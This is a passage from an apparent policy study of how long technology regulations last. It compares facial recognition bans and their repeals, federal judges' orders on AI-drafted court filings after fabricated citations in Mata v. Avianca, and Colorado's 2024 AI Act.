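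Many more cities acted after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Technology companies had lobbied hard against bans, but IBM now told Congress that it would stop offering facial recognition, as New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) recounts. Boston, Easthampton and Cambridge in Massachusetts all passed bans in 2020, according to The Crime Report, and Boston's vote came in June. In September, Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that also covered private businesses (Biometric Update's *Portland, Oregon bans face biometrics for businesses and local police* called it the strictest to date). In Minneapolis, a local coalition narrowed its campaign to facial recognition after the killing, and the council passed a ban unanimously in February 2021, according to Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren’t More Cities Banning It?*

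Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. The count omits a near-total ban that Anchorage, Alaska, passed in April 2023, reported in Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Even so, new bans had become rarer before any government repealed one.

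Theories of symbolic politics predict a burst of adoptions after a publicised incident. Springfield, Massachusetts, fits this account well. Some councillors there wanted to block facial recognition even though the police said they had no plans to use it, and the council later agreed with the mayor on a temporary ban. But the bans in New Orleans and Vermont took away a technology that police were already using.

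### What happened to the main bans

| Place | Adopted | Fate by late 2026 | Date of change | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | No formal repeal reported, but voters loosened other limits on police surveillance | March 2024 | Wider police powers, not facial recognition in particular |
| California (body cameras) | 2019 | Expired | 1 January 2023 | The law had an expiry date, and police resisted an extension |
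| Vermont | 2020 | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases | 2021 | Investigators had to search seized images by hand |
| Boston | June 2020 | No repeal reported | None | None |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | No repeal reported | None | None |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | Loosened to allow searches for listed crimes | July 2022 | Rising violent crime |
| Virginia (local and campus police) | 2021 | Replaced by rules on permitted uses | April 2022 | Value in investigations, with accuracy tests as a safeguard |

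The evidence that a ban survived is mostly a lack of news that it ended, so it is weaker than the evidence that a ban ended. EFF's list, for example, still includes New Orleans.

Vermont's moratorium came with a package of police reforms. In February 2021 the state's attorney general asked legislators to loosen it so that police could use facial recognition on devices seized in child sexual abuse cases, as VTDigger (2021) reported. Investigators had done this for years. Without the tool they had to look through up to millions of images by hand, the head of the state's task force said in a later report by VTDigger (2021). A Senate committee backed the exception 5–0. Of all these changes, this one came closest to being based on a ban's observed effects, since the witnesses had worked both with and without the tool, though they also had an interest in getting it back.

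California's ban expired on a date that state senators had added to the bill. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), law enforcement resisted the ACLU's attempt to make the ban permanent, and an ACLU lawyer said news reports of retail theft had caught lawmakers' attention.

San Francisco's ban is harder to classify. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, weakened controls on police surveillance in general. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), published by the local news site 48 Hills, argues that the ban no longer has any effect. But in May 2024, The Washington Post still described the city as one where police could not use facial recognition. Proposition E seems to have loosened the surrounding rules rather than repealed the ban.

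Boston bans police use of facial recognition, but Massachusetts law only regulates it. In July 2025 some legislators were trying to tighten the state law, according to Vermont Public's *Legislators, advocates again seek to tighten facial recognition tech. in Massachusetts* (2025).

### Virginia's replacement law

Virginia's 2021 ban stopped local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators voted to lift it in March 2022, eight months after it took effect. The Virginia General Assembly replaced it with *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), which permits 14 uses, including identifying suspects, crime victims and missing people. The software must identify at least 98 percent of true matches in a federal test and perform about equally well across demographic groups. Police cannot use it to follow people in real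 time or to establish probable cause for a warrant, and departments that use it must publish yearly reports. These rules were still in the Code of Virginia in March 2026.

Several Virginia lawmakers said they had seen the ban as a temporary measure to give them time to evaluate the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). That suggests they relaxed it because of what they had learned, but the evidence they could cite was about the software's accuracy, which had improved in federal tests. No one presented figures on crimes the ban had kept police from solving or wrongful arrests it had prevented.

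Lobbying is a better documented cause. The first ban had passed with little input from developers. In 2022 company lobbyists came prepared, according to Democratic senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored SB 741, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SB 741 Support Letter* urged legislators to pass the bill. But the sheriff's office in Surovell's own county, Fairfax, told FFXnow (2022) that it did not have the technology and had no plans to acquire it.

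Virginia's voters also elected a Republican governor and House majority in November 2021, after the ban passed. But the bill that replaced the ban had a Democratic sponsor, and 16 Democratic and 11 Republican senators voted for it, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a lobby group that favoured the bill. The change of party control alone therefore explains little about why the ban was replaced.

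### New Orleans before and after its reversal

The New Orleans ban began with a campaign by the local group Eye on Surveillance, which drafted a broad ordinance with councillor Jason Williams. The council removed most of its oversight rules but kept a ban on four technologies, including facial recognition. A month before the vote, the news site The Lens revealed that police were getting facial recognition searches from state and federal agencies after years of denying that they used the technology. The council passed the ordinance 6–1 in December 2020 (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020).

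Nineteen months later the council voted to let police request searches again, for 39 listed crimes. Killings had reached levels last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina, according to Insurance Journal. The mayor, the police and the NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred businesses and civic groups, pressed for the change. Williams, who had helped write the ban and was now the district attorney, told the council that the technology "could be an amazing tool". An election in late 2021 had also replaced most of the council. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) names the four members who voted for the change and the two who voted against it, so its count is more reliable than The Lens's 5–2.

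Violence was rising in most large American cities, so the crime figures were weak evidence against the ban. When councillors asked for data to support the request, the police said they had not tracked how they used the technology or how much it helped, according to Ng's 2023 Politico investigation, *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’*.

Two weeks after the repeal, its opponents won a unanimous council vote to make the police report their facial recognition requests and any arrests to the council. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the sponsors also wanted a judge to approve each search, but dropped the idea because the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough.

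These reports are the best available evidence of what the repeal achieved. Over about eleven months, police made 19 requests, and 15 led to a search. Nine searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Police made one arrest based on the technology, in September 2023. Fourteen of the 15 searches concerned a Black suspect. There were too few searches to establish how useful facial recognition could be, especially as the ordinance limited it to serious crimes, but the results did not support the claim that police needed it to reduce violence.

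The results did not change the council's position. Opponents told Ng that they were still outnumbered, and councillor JP Morrell said he would not propose a new ban without the votes. Eugene Green, who had introduced the repeal, said that solving one crime in ten years without abuse would be a victory, a standard that does not require a high success rate. The council's response resembles the British finding that ministers closed agencies without regard to their performance.

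In 2025 the council declined to loosen the rules further. Project NOLA, a private camera network, had been sending officers live alerts when its cameras recognised a wanted person. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April after questions about their legality, then asked for looser rules. Green and fellow councillor Oliver Thomas wrote an ordinance to allow more uses, but Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

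Helena Moreno, a co-author of the 2020 ban, is now mayor of New Orleans, but the city has not so far restored it. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the city announced it would not apply for federal money for high-tech policing. The grant also required cooperation with deportations, so the refusal is weak evidence of the city's views on facial recognition.

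### What police did under the bans

Police in Boston, Easthampton and Northampton could still receive facial recognition findings from other agencies despite local bans, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). The Washington Post found that San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the city's ban took effect, and none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

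According to the ACLU, New Orleans police did not fully obey the city's looser rules either. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails in which officers were still sending photos of suspects to Project NOLA in November 2025, seven months after the announced pause. The department dismissed complaints, saying these requests were not a "use" of the technology.

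A ban may last longer if it has gaps. Police who can ask a neighbouring force for a search have less reason to demand repeal, and a council that knows about the requests can still say that the city has a ban. Nobody has tested this idea, and New Orleans is a partial counterexample. Its ban let police use results that no city official had requested or known about, but police still campaigned against the ban.

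No published study seems to have measured how the bans affected crime, clearance rates or wrongful arrests. The closest research is on adoption of the technology. Ng reports a study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson in which arrests of Black adults rose 55 percent and arrests of white adults fell 21 percent after police departments began using facial recognition. Johnson did not have enough data to say that the technology caused these changes.

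### Reversals and the six predictions

The reversals might have spread from one place to another. Former delegate Lashrecse Aird, who led the effort for Virginia's first ban, said companies wanted the law that replaced it as a model for defeating bans across the country. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) presented New Orleans as part of a wider trend. But supporters of the New Orleans repeal mainly cited murders, not Virginia, and no other ban in the table ended by a vote afterwards. Opinion on a related technology has moved the other way. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove its licence plate cameras after several members changed their minds, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026).

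Of the six predictions about which rules end sooner, the table best supports the one about organised opposition. Police, prosecutors or companies pressed for change in Vermont, Virginia and New Orleans, and police resisted an extension in California. However, the New Orleans ban also had organised defenders. Eye on Surveillance fought the repeal, and EPIC (2022) joined a national coalition that asked the council to keep the ban. A proper test would also compare how hard police fought the bans in Boston and Portland.

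As predicted, the governing coalition changed in New Orleans and Virginia before they reversed their bans. Judging by the reported reasons, no such change came before Vermont made an exception to its ban.

All three state bans in the table changed or lapsed, but only one of the four city bans was formally loosened. This fits poorly with the prediction that rules are short-lived when they are easy to undo, because state laws take more votes to undo than city ordinances. State bans affect more police forces and a larger market, which may attract enough lobbying to outweigh the extra votes.

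The bans in the table do not really test the remaining predictions. Every ban was in force before it changed, so the table gives no evidence on whether rules are more vulnerable before they take effect. Each ban also took away a power that police would otherwise have had, so none merely repeated an existing duty. Campaigners' models influenced both bans that lasted and bans that ended, so copying cannot easily explain the difference.

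The evidence above comes from seven bans. Four of them changed, but legislators or councillors voted to end only two outright. The wider group of bans looks more durable. Vermont and 21 local governments had passed bans at some point by March 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Fight for the Future reported in Governing. If New Orleans is the only one of the 21 to have repealed its ban, and the bans have been in force for about six years on average, the yearly hazard is a little under 1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the federal agencies in Lewis's study. Three unreported repeals in smaller towns would raise it to about 3 percent.

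## Judges' orders on AI in court filings

Far more judges have issued AI rules than cities have banned police facial recognition, and most of those judges can withdraw their rules without anyone else's approval. If rules that are easy to undo end quickly, that pattern should appear in the judges' orders.

### Mata v. Avianca and the first orders

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases nobody could find. In early May 2023 the court ordered them to explain why it should not sanction them. Six of the cases appeared to be "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had done the research with ChatGPT, and according to an affidavit, its answers had included assurances that the material was reliable. The court sanctioned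 the lawyers in June.

Other judges did not wait for that ruling. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, date the alarm to 27 May, when The New York Times reported the story. Brantley Starr issued his certification order three days later. AI platforms had many uses in the law, Starr wrote, but "legal briefing is not one of them", as Legal Dive reported. Three more federal judges had orders of their own by 8 June:

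- On 31 May Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, told parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and to name the tool.
- On 6 June Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required disclosure of any AI at all, generative or not, and a certification that every citation was accurate.
- On 8 June Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required parties to identify the program and the passages it had drafted, and to certify that no confidential business information had reached anyone unauthorised.

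Before the end of June, courts in Manitoba and Yukon had issued their own directions.

The first four judges were reacting to the same news, but each wrote a different rule. Starr wanted one certificate at the start of a case, Baylson wanted a statement in each filing that involved AI, and Vaden was mainly worried about confidentiality. The judges seem more likely to have reacted separately than to have copied one another. Fuentes had certainly read Starr's order, though, because he quoted its remark that AI holds "no allegiance to any client" a day after Starr posted it. Starr's example may have encouraged Fuentes to act, even though he adopted a different rule.

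### What Rule 11 already required

All four judges were adding to a duty that lawyers already had. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing in a civil case certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The signer also certifies, on the same basis, that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials are warranted. A court can sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party for a violation. Rule 26(g) imposes a similar duty on the requests and responses that parties exchange before trial.

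A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up breaks Rule 11, whether or not the judge has an AI order. Starr and Fuentes acknowledged this in their orders. *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) reported that Texas lawyers who praised Starr's order in June 2023 called it a necessary reminder of professional obligations.

A rule requiring lawyers to certify that someone checked the citations largely repeats what their signature already means under Rule 11. A disclosure rule adds a duty, since Rule 11 does not require lawyers to say which tools they used. An outright ban on drafting with AI adds an even larger duty.

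### Copied sentences

Later orders share much more text than the first four did. Judge Jeffrey Cole, a magistrate judge in the same Chicago court as Fuentes, wrote that he based his order on Starr's. Matthew Kacsmaryk, a colleague of Starr's in the Northern District of Texas, repeats Starr's heading and text in the AI requirement on his page of the court's website.

Kacsmaryk used a later version of Starr's order, as his text includes the additions Starr made after first posting it. The first version, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, applied to "all attorneys" and asked whether AI had drafted the filing. By the time Grossman, Grimm and Brown quoted the order that summer, Starr had extended it to people representing themselves and asked them to attest to how they would prepare every filing in the case.

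Orders by Leslie Kobayashi in Hawaii and Scott Palk in Oklahoma also share two full sentences. Both require anyone who uses generative AI to name the tool and certify that they checked whatever it drafted, "including all citations and legal authority". Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* and Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* give the texts. One judge may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third.

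The clearest traces of shared wording are in Texas. In April 2025 John Love, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Texas, required a certificate that the party had checked any portion of the document "drafted or assisted by the tool". It is odd to describe a tool as assisting a portion of a document, yet the same phrase appears in the order Gonzalez (2026) signed for cases in the Western District on 25 June 2026, and in one Marcia Crone issued in the Eastern District less than a month later. Gonzalez and Crone also require, in nearly identical sentences, a certification that using AI has not exposed confidential or privileged information to an unauthorised party. Vaden had used much the same wording three years before.

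Love's order also contains a passage that fits badly with the rest, which is one of the signs of emulation. Love requires every filing to come with a certificate stating whether the party used AI, but also presumes that a party who files no certificate is certifying that AI played no part. That presumption makes the certificate unnecessary for parties who did not use AI. It closely resembles the local rule of the neighbouring Northern District, where it makes sense because only briefs prepared with AI need a disclosure. Love may have wanted a fallback for lawyers who forget, but borrowing from two models is at least as likely.

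Reminders that Rule 11 applies have spread through copying too. Iain Johnston, a district judge in the Northern District of Illinois, wrote in the court's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a reasonable AI order would be a terse reminder to follow the existing rules, and cited Grossman, Grimm and Brown. His own reminder refers to Rules 11(b) and 26(g) and covers anyone using AI, "counsel and unrepresented parties alike". The current text from Sharon Johnson Coleman, a judge of the same court, has the same phrase and refers to the same rules.

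All this copying shows that judges read one another's orders, but not why they wanted an order in the first place.

### How Fuentes's order shrank

Fuentes is the best-known judge to have withdrawn an AI order, but he did it in stages, over more than a year.

1. On 31 May 2023 he required disclosure of AI use and of the tool, as the text in Fuentes (2023), in *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes*, shows.
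2. A version dated 8 June 2023 added the manner in which the party had used the tool.
3. On 2 April 2024 he dropped the details. Parties still had to disclose that they had used generative AI, but no longer which tool, according to Ropes & Gray's tracker.
4. He then asked for disclosure without requiring it.
5. In December 2024 he replaced the request with the AI policy of the Illinois Supreme Court, under which courts should not require lawyers to disclose AI use in their pleadings.
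6. By September 2026 he relied on Rule 11 and had no separate disclosure requirement, according to Sidley's *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026).

Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order* reported that Fuentes explained the withdrawal at the American Bar Association's annual meeting in Chicago, calling the order no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. He had watched lawyers comply with it for most of a year, so this was learning of a kind. But he cited the order's burden, and did not say that false citations had become rarer or that the order had failed to prevent them.

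The Illinois Supreme Court has no authority over a federal magistrate judge, so its policy could not have forced the change. Fuentes chose to follow a respected body that had looked at the same question. The policy does cover state judges, but not all of them stopped writing orders. In May 2025, a Lake County trial judge issued the Nineteenth Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courtroom C-204* (2025), which sets AI rules for a single courtroom.

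In 2023 Fuentes wrote that he would continue to treat a signature as a promise by "living, breathing, thinking human beings" that they had read every case they cited. That sentence was still in the order in September 2026, but the disclosure requirement, which had given lawyers a new task, was gone.

Coleman's order changed in the same direction. In June 2025 it barred parties from drafting with AI, according to Ropes & Gray. Sidley's text from September 2026 allows AI if the filer complies with Rule 11, and prohibits only AI-generated research that contains false propositions or nonexistent cases.

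These two cases are evidence against the prediction that rules repeating an existing duty end sooner. Both judges kept the part that repeated Rule 11 and dropped the part that went beyond it. A reminder adds no work for lawyers, so nobody asks the judge to remove it, but a disclosure requirement raises questions about what counts as using AI, and the judge has to answer them.

### The argument that Rule 11 is enough

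Grossman, Grimm (a retired federal judge) and Brown set out the main case against the orders in 2023. They argue that if the threat of Rule 11 sanctions does not deter a lawyer, a single judge's order is unlikely to. Lawyers can also lose their licence for breaching their ethical duties to be competent, to be honest with courts and to protect clients' secrets, so a judge's own order adds little to the penalties they face.

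Critics also object to how judges wrote the orders. A lawyer who corrects a brief with the writing assistant Grammarly cannot always tell whether to disclose it. Some orders covered existing AI features in legal databases that carried no risk of invented cases. Because each judge's order differs, a lawyer with cases before several judges can easily break one by accident. Some lawyers will avoid AI to be safe, which most hurts people who can't afford a lawyer.

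Grossman told Law360 that orders requiring the lead trial lawyer to verify AI text personally don't fit large cases, where that lawyer rarely checks the citations. Lawyers ordered to keep every prompt may decide that the records would expose their strategy. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* likewise warns that compelled disclosure could intrude on privileged material and lawyers' preparatory work. It notes that a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer over fictitious ChatGPT citations in November 2023 without needing a special AI rule.

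Judges who issued orders replied that lawyers evidently did not know what Rule 11 required of them. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that lawyers caught with invented cases kept arguing they hadn't known AI could produce them. Lawyers can learn this in advance from an order. Gene Pratter, a judge in Pennsylvania, said lawyers "should be putting their own skin in the game" and compared the requirement to an older one, under which people representing themselves must disclose help from a lawyer who has not appeared in the case.

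The critics are right that a certification rule adds no legal duty, but it may still have an effect, just as some drivers slow down when they see a sign that repeats the speed limit. Kang's argument also weakens with time. By 2026 a lawyer could hardly claim never to have heard of invented citations, so an order meant to inform people should have become less useful.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown suggested that courts post notices on their websites or adopt district-wide rules after public comment. They also did not object to requiring people without lawyers to disclose help from AI. Courts have since used all of these approaches, and many have also kept individual orders.

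### More orders, few withdrawals

In February 2024, Law360 counted 23 standing orders on AI by federal judges. They came from about 2 percent of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges, and more than a third were issued from May to July 2023. By June 2024 the count was 28, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

Later figures are much larger, but they cover different things. Ropes & Gray (2026) announced in May 2026 that its tracker held more than 550 standing orders, local rules and decisions, and was adding 10 to 15 decisions on misuse of AI every week. At that rate, it would add 260 to 390 decisions in half a year, so a large part of the total must be rulings in single cases. An undated later version of Ropes & Gray's database lists 190 entries under required disclosure or verification, up from 161 in the version described earlier,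 while entries under prohibition stayed at five.

Sidley's survey better shows what judges currently ask for, though it covers only the most popular courts for patent cases. It lists 28 judges with AI provisions in six federal districts. Two years earlier, Law360 had found 28 orders in the whole country. Seventeen of the 28 judges require a separate disclosure, declaration or certificate. The other eleven only remind filers of their duties or treat the signature on a filing as the certification.

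The judges' approaches differ by court. In the Central District of California, nine of the twelve judges in the survey require something extra, and seven of those nine use the same declaration. In the Northern District of Illinois, where Fuentes and Coleman sit, all four surveyed judges only remind lawyers of their existing duties. Judges seem to pay attention to what colleagues on the same court do, both when adding duties and when removing them.

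New orders have also become milder on average. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) reports that a few of the earliest orders banned AI drafting, while some recent ones only restated Rule 11. In May 2025, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a Texas judge, added such a reminder to her procedures and referred to a colleague's order. In January 2026, an Oklahoma magistrate judge revised his guidance so that it opened with Rule 11 and the duty of candour (Robertson, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, 2026). Shannon Capone Kirk, who leads AI strategy at the law firm behind the tracker, said judges were issuing fewer standing orders because they increasingly relied on longstanding rules (Ropes & Gray, *Shannon Capone Kirk Featured in Reuters Article on Judicial AI Policies*, 2025).

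Trial courts in Texas have instead continued to adopt AI rules. The Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes all of Texas, decided in June 2024 not to adopt its proposed certification rule. Daniel Linna, a law lecturer at Northwestern University, told Law360 that he expected the decision to dissuade other courts, and that judges with orders should revoke them. Also in June 2024, the Northern District of Texas signed its own disclosure rule. Under its *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024), the judge in a case can also ask which parts of a brief AI prepared. The orders from Love, Gonzalez and Crone came later. In October 2025, judges of at least six trial courts in Denton County signed the *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes a certificate for lawyers and people representing themselves to sign.

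On 1 December 2025, the Eastern District of Texas extended its local rule on verifying computer-generated text from people without lawyers to everyone. The court explained that it had seen "an increasing number of filings that improperly utilized generative artificial intelligence", as quoted in Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The new text repeats Rule 11 and does not require disclosure, so lawyers gained no new duty.

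Florida's Supreme Court has banned local AI disclosure rules, but the ban does not affect the Middle District of Florida, which is a federal court. That court's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a form on which filers swear, under penalty of perjury, that they did not use AI "in any way".

New York chose a weaker form of central control. Under Part 161 of the state's court rules, in effect since June 2026, courts should not require disclosure of AI use, but individual judges have discretion and can keep disclosure orders they already had. If many drop their orders anyway, that would suggest that a higher court's example can end such rules without forcing judges to drop them, but the policy is too recent to show this.

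The table follows seven early or well-documented orders. They are the ones that sources allow anyone to trace, not a random sample.

| Judge or court | Original requirement | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, Northern Texas | Certificate in each case | No withdrawal reported |
| Fuentes, Northern Illinois | Disclosure of AI use and tool | Softened in stages to a reminder of Rule 11 |
| Cole, Northern Illinois | Order based on Starr's | Judge left the court in 2025 |
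| Coleman, Northern Illinois | Ban on drafting with AI | Softened to compliance with Rule 11 |
| Kang, Northern California | Rules on AI use, confidentiality and records | In force, with labelling of AI text |
| Martínez-Olguín, Northern California | Lead counsel verifies AI text and keeps prompts | In force in August 2026 |
| Eighteenth Judicial Circuit, Florida | Order on AI in filings | Rescinded in 2026 |

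Starr's certificate form is on the court's website, but he may no longer enforce it. The Northern District has adopted its own disclosure rule, so he could drop the certificate and still learn about AI use in briefs. Cole's service ended in 2025, according to Ezel's *Jeffrey N. Cole*, a profile by a legal technology company, so his order would have lapsed without anyone deciding against it.

If the federal orders from Fuentes, Cole and Coleman were all among the 28 that Law360 counted in June 2024, and the other 25 are still in force, then about 11 percent ended or softened in a little over two years, or roughly 5 percent a year. That is somewhat higher than the 3.8 percent for the federal agencies in Lewis's study, and well above the rate for facial recognition bans. Nobody has checked the other 25 orders, so the true figure could be much higher. However, one of the three orders ended only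 because the judge left office.

Even at several times that rate of withdrawal, the number of orders would have grown. The idea that judges rushed to adopt AI rules and then reconsidered fits one court in Illinois and part of Florida, where the state's highest court made the decision.

### Are the orders only for show?

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, thinks that signalling concern is a large part of the appeal of orders on AI. In January 2026, she wrote in *Between hype and fear* that disclosure and certification orders issued after well-publicised mistakes show the public and the bar "that courts are paying attention" (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). But knowing that a lawyer used AI doesn't show whether a brief is accurate, and a certificate can make a careless brief look careful. She deliberately published guidance instead of an order.

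Kang, who defends his order, gives a similar account of its purpose. He told Law360 that by issuing such orders publicly, he hoped to "help promote public trust in the judicial system". A critic and a defender therefore agree that the orders send a signal, but disagree about whether it is useful. The timing of the first orders also fits this explanation, since they came days after a newspaper story.

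Federal judges, however, do not stand for election, so they have less to gain from a show of concern than the legislators in most theories of symbolic politics. Many orders also carry penalties. In the Central District of California, Judge John Walter warns that he will strike filings without the certification, and Judge Kenly Kiya Kato imposes a $500 sanction per violation. In New Jersey, Judge Evelyn Padin may refer violators to a disciplinary committee.

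Judges have enforced at least one disclosure rule. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade of the Northern District of Texas found that a plaintiff's lawyer had used generative AI in a response to a motion for summary judgment without disclosing it, and held that he had violated both the local rule and Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) emphasised that the lawyer was not sanctioned for fake citations.

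This ruling is evidence against the view that such rules are purely symbolic, although one sanction cannot show that enforcement is common. The ruling also weakens the argument that the rules are redundant, because the lawyer broke a duty that Rule 11 does not impose. In December 2024, another federal judge in Dallas held that the rule applies only to briefs, so a man representing himself could not have broken it by drafting his complaint with AI (Law360, *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says*, 2024).

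### Nobody has measured the effect on false citations

No court appears to have measured whether its order reduced false citations. Judges who widened their rules cited the growing number of bad filings, which doesn't show whether the earlier rules had worked. Love wrote in 2025 that the court "now finds it necessary to impose additional requirements". The Eastern District's local rule already told people without lawyers to verify AI text. The court could have checked whether their filings had improved, but in its published explanation it mentioned only that misuse was increasing.

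Hardly any of these adoptions count as learning by the definition used here, because judges learned that lawyers misuse AI but not whether certificates prevent it.

A judge's order on AI does not always prevent false citations. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a lawyer cited at least one nonexistent case to a judge whose standing order addressed AI and unverified citations. The case does not show whether the order prevented other mistakes, because those would have left no record.

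Neither side of the debate predicted the outcome well. In 2024 Grossman expected the problem of fake citations to go away as lawyers learned the limits of AI, but two years later Ropes & Gray was still logging 10 to 15 new decisions on misuse a week. Some of the increase must reflect greater use of AI and closer checking by judges and opponents. Still, neither the existing sanctions nor hundreds of orders have ended the problem. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. This would test the citation itself instead of relying on the lawyer's word, because a lawyer cannot easily file a copy of a case that does not exist.

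Researchers could measure whether certification orders reduce citations to nonexistent cases, because federal courts generally assign cases among their district judges at random. In the Northern District of California, Judges Eumi Lee and Araceli Martínez-Olguín require lead counsel to certify that they have verified AI text, while Judges Trina Thompson and Rita Lin only remind lawyers of their responsibility. Researchers could run every brief filed before the four judges through citation-checking software and compare how often nonexistent cases appear. Counting only the ones that opponents noticed would not work, since a certificate might also make opponents less suspicious.

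The main difficulty is the number of briefs needed. If one brief in 1,000 contains an invented case and a certificate halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 briefs from each pair of judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If one brief in 100 contains an invented case, they would need about 4,700. Pooling several districts would help, as long as researchers compared judges only with others in the same court. Lawyers who appear before all four judges might also start checking every brief because one judge requires a certificate, in which case the comparison would show no effect even though the certificate was working.

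## Colorado's AI Act, from adoption to repeal

Colorado's lawmakers replaced their AI act three days short of two years after the governor signed it, before the state had enforced any of it, even though a state law is harder to undo than a judge's order. The replacement won far more votes than the original.

### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Such a decision affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The Act placed duties on developers, who build the systems, such as a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, and on deployers, who use them, such as an employer that ranks applicants with that software.

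Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a company could break the law without intending to discriminate. For instance, hiring software that gives applicants lower scores for career breaks might reject more women than men, even if nobody designed it to consider sex.

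Deployers had to do several other things:

- run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
- assess the impact of each system at least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification
- tell people before the decision that AI would play a part in it
- after an unfavourable decision, give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible
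- report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days

Developers had to give deployers the documents they needed for these tasks and report known risks of discrimination. A company that met all its requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

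These duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, more than 20 months after the signing.

### One draft for several states

The act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, belonged to a multistate working group of legislators that Connecticut senator James Maroney had brought together to coordinate AI bills. Maroney's own bill, SB 2, was before the Connecticut Senate that same spring, and Delegate Michelle Maldonado sponsored a similar bill, HB 2094, in Virginia in 2025. The Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia bills all required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and defined that duty through the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions". Legislators in three states are very unlikely to have chosen the same terms independently.

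Some of the Act's wording came from abroad. Its definition of an AI system closely follows that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Act also exempts software meant to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", a phrase that appears in the European Union's AI Act.

The shared text is good evidence of diffusion but not of ordinary emulation, because no American state had such a law to copy when Rodriguez introduced the bill. The EU's law was not yet in force, so legislators had no results to learn from. They were writing a common rule together, and part of the appeal was that companies would face similar requirements in each state, a benefit that depended on other states passing their bills.

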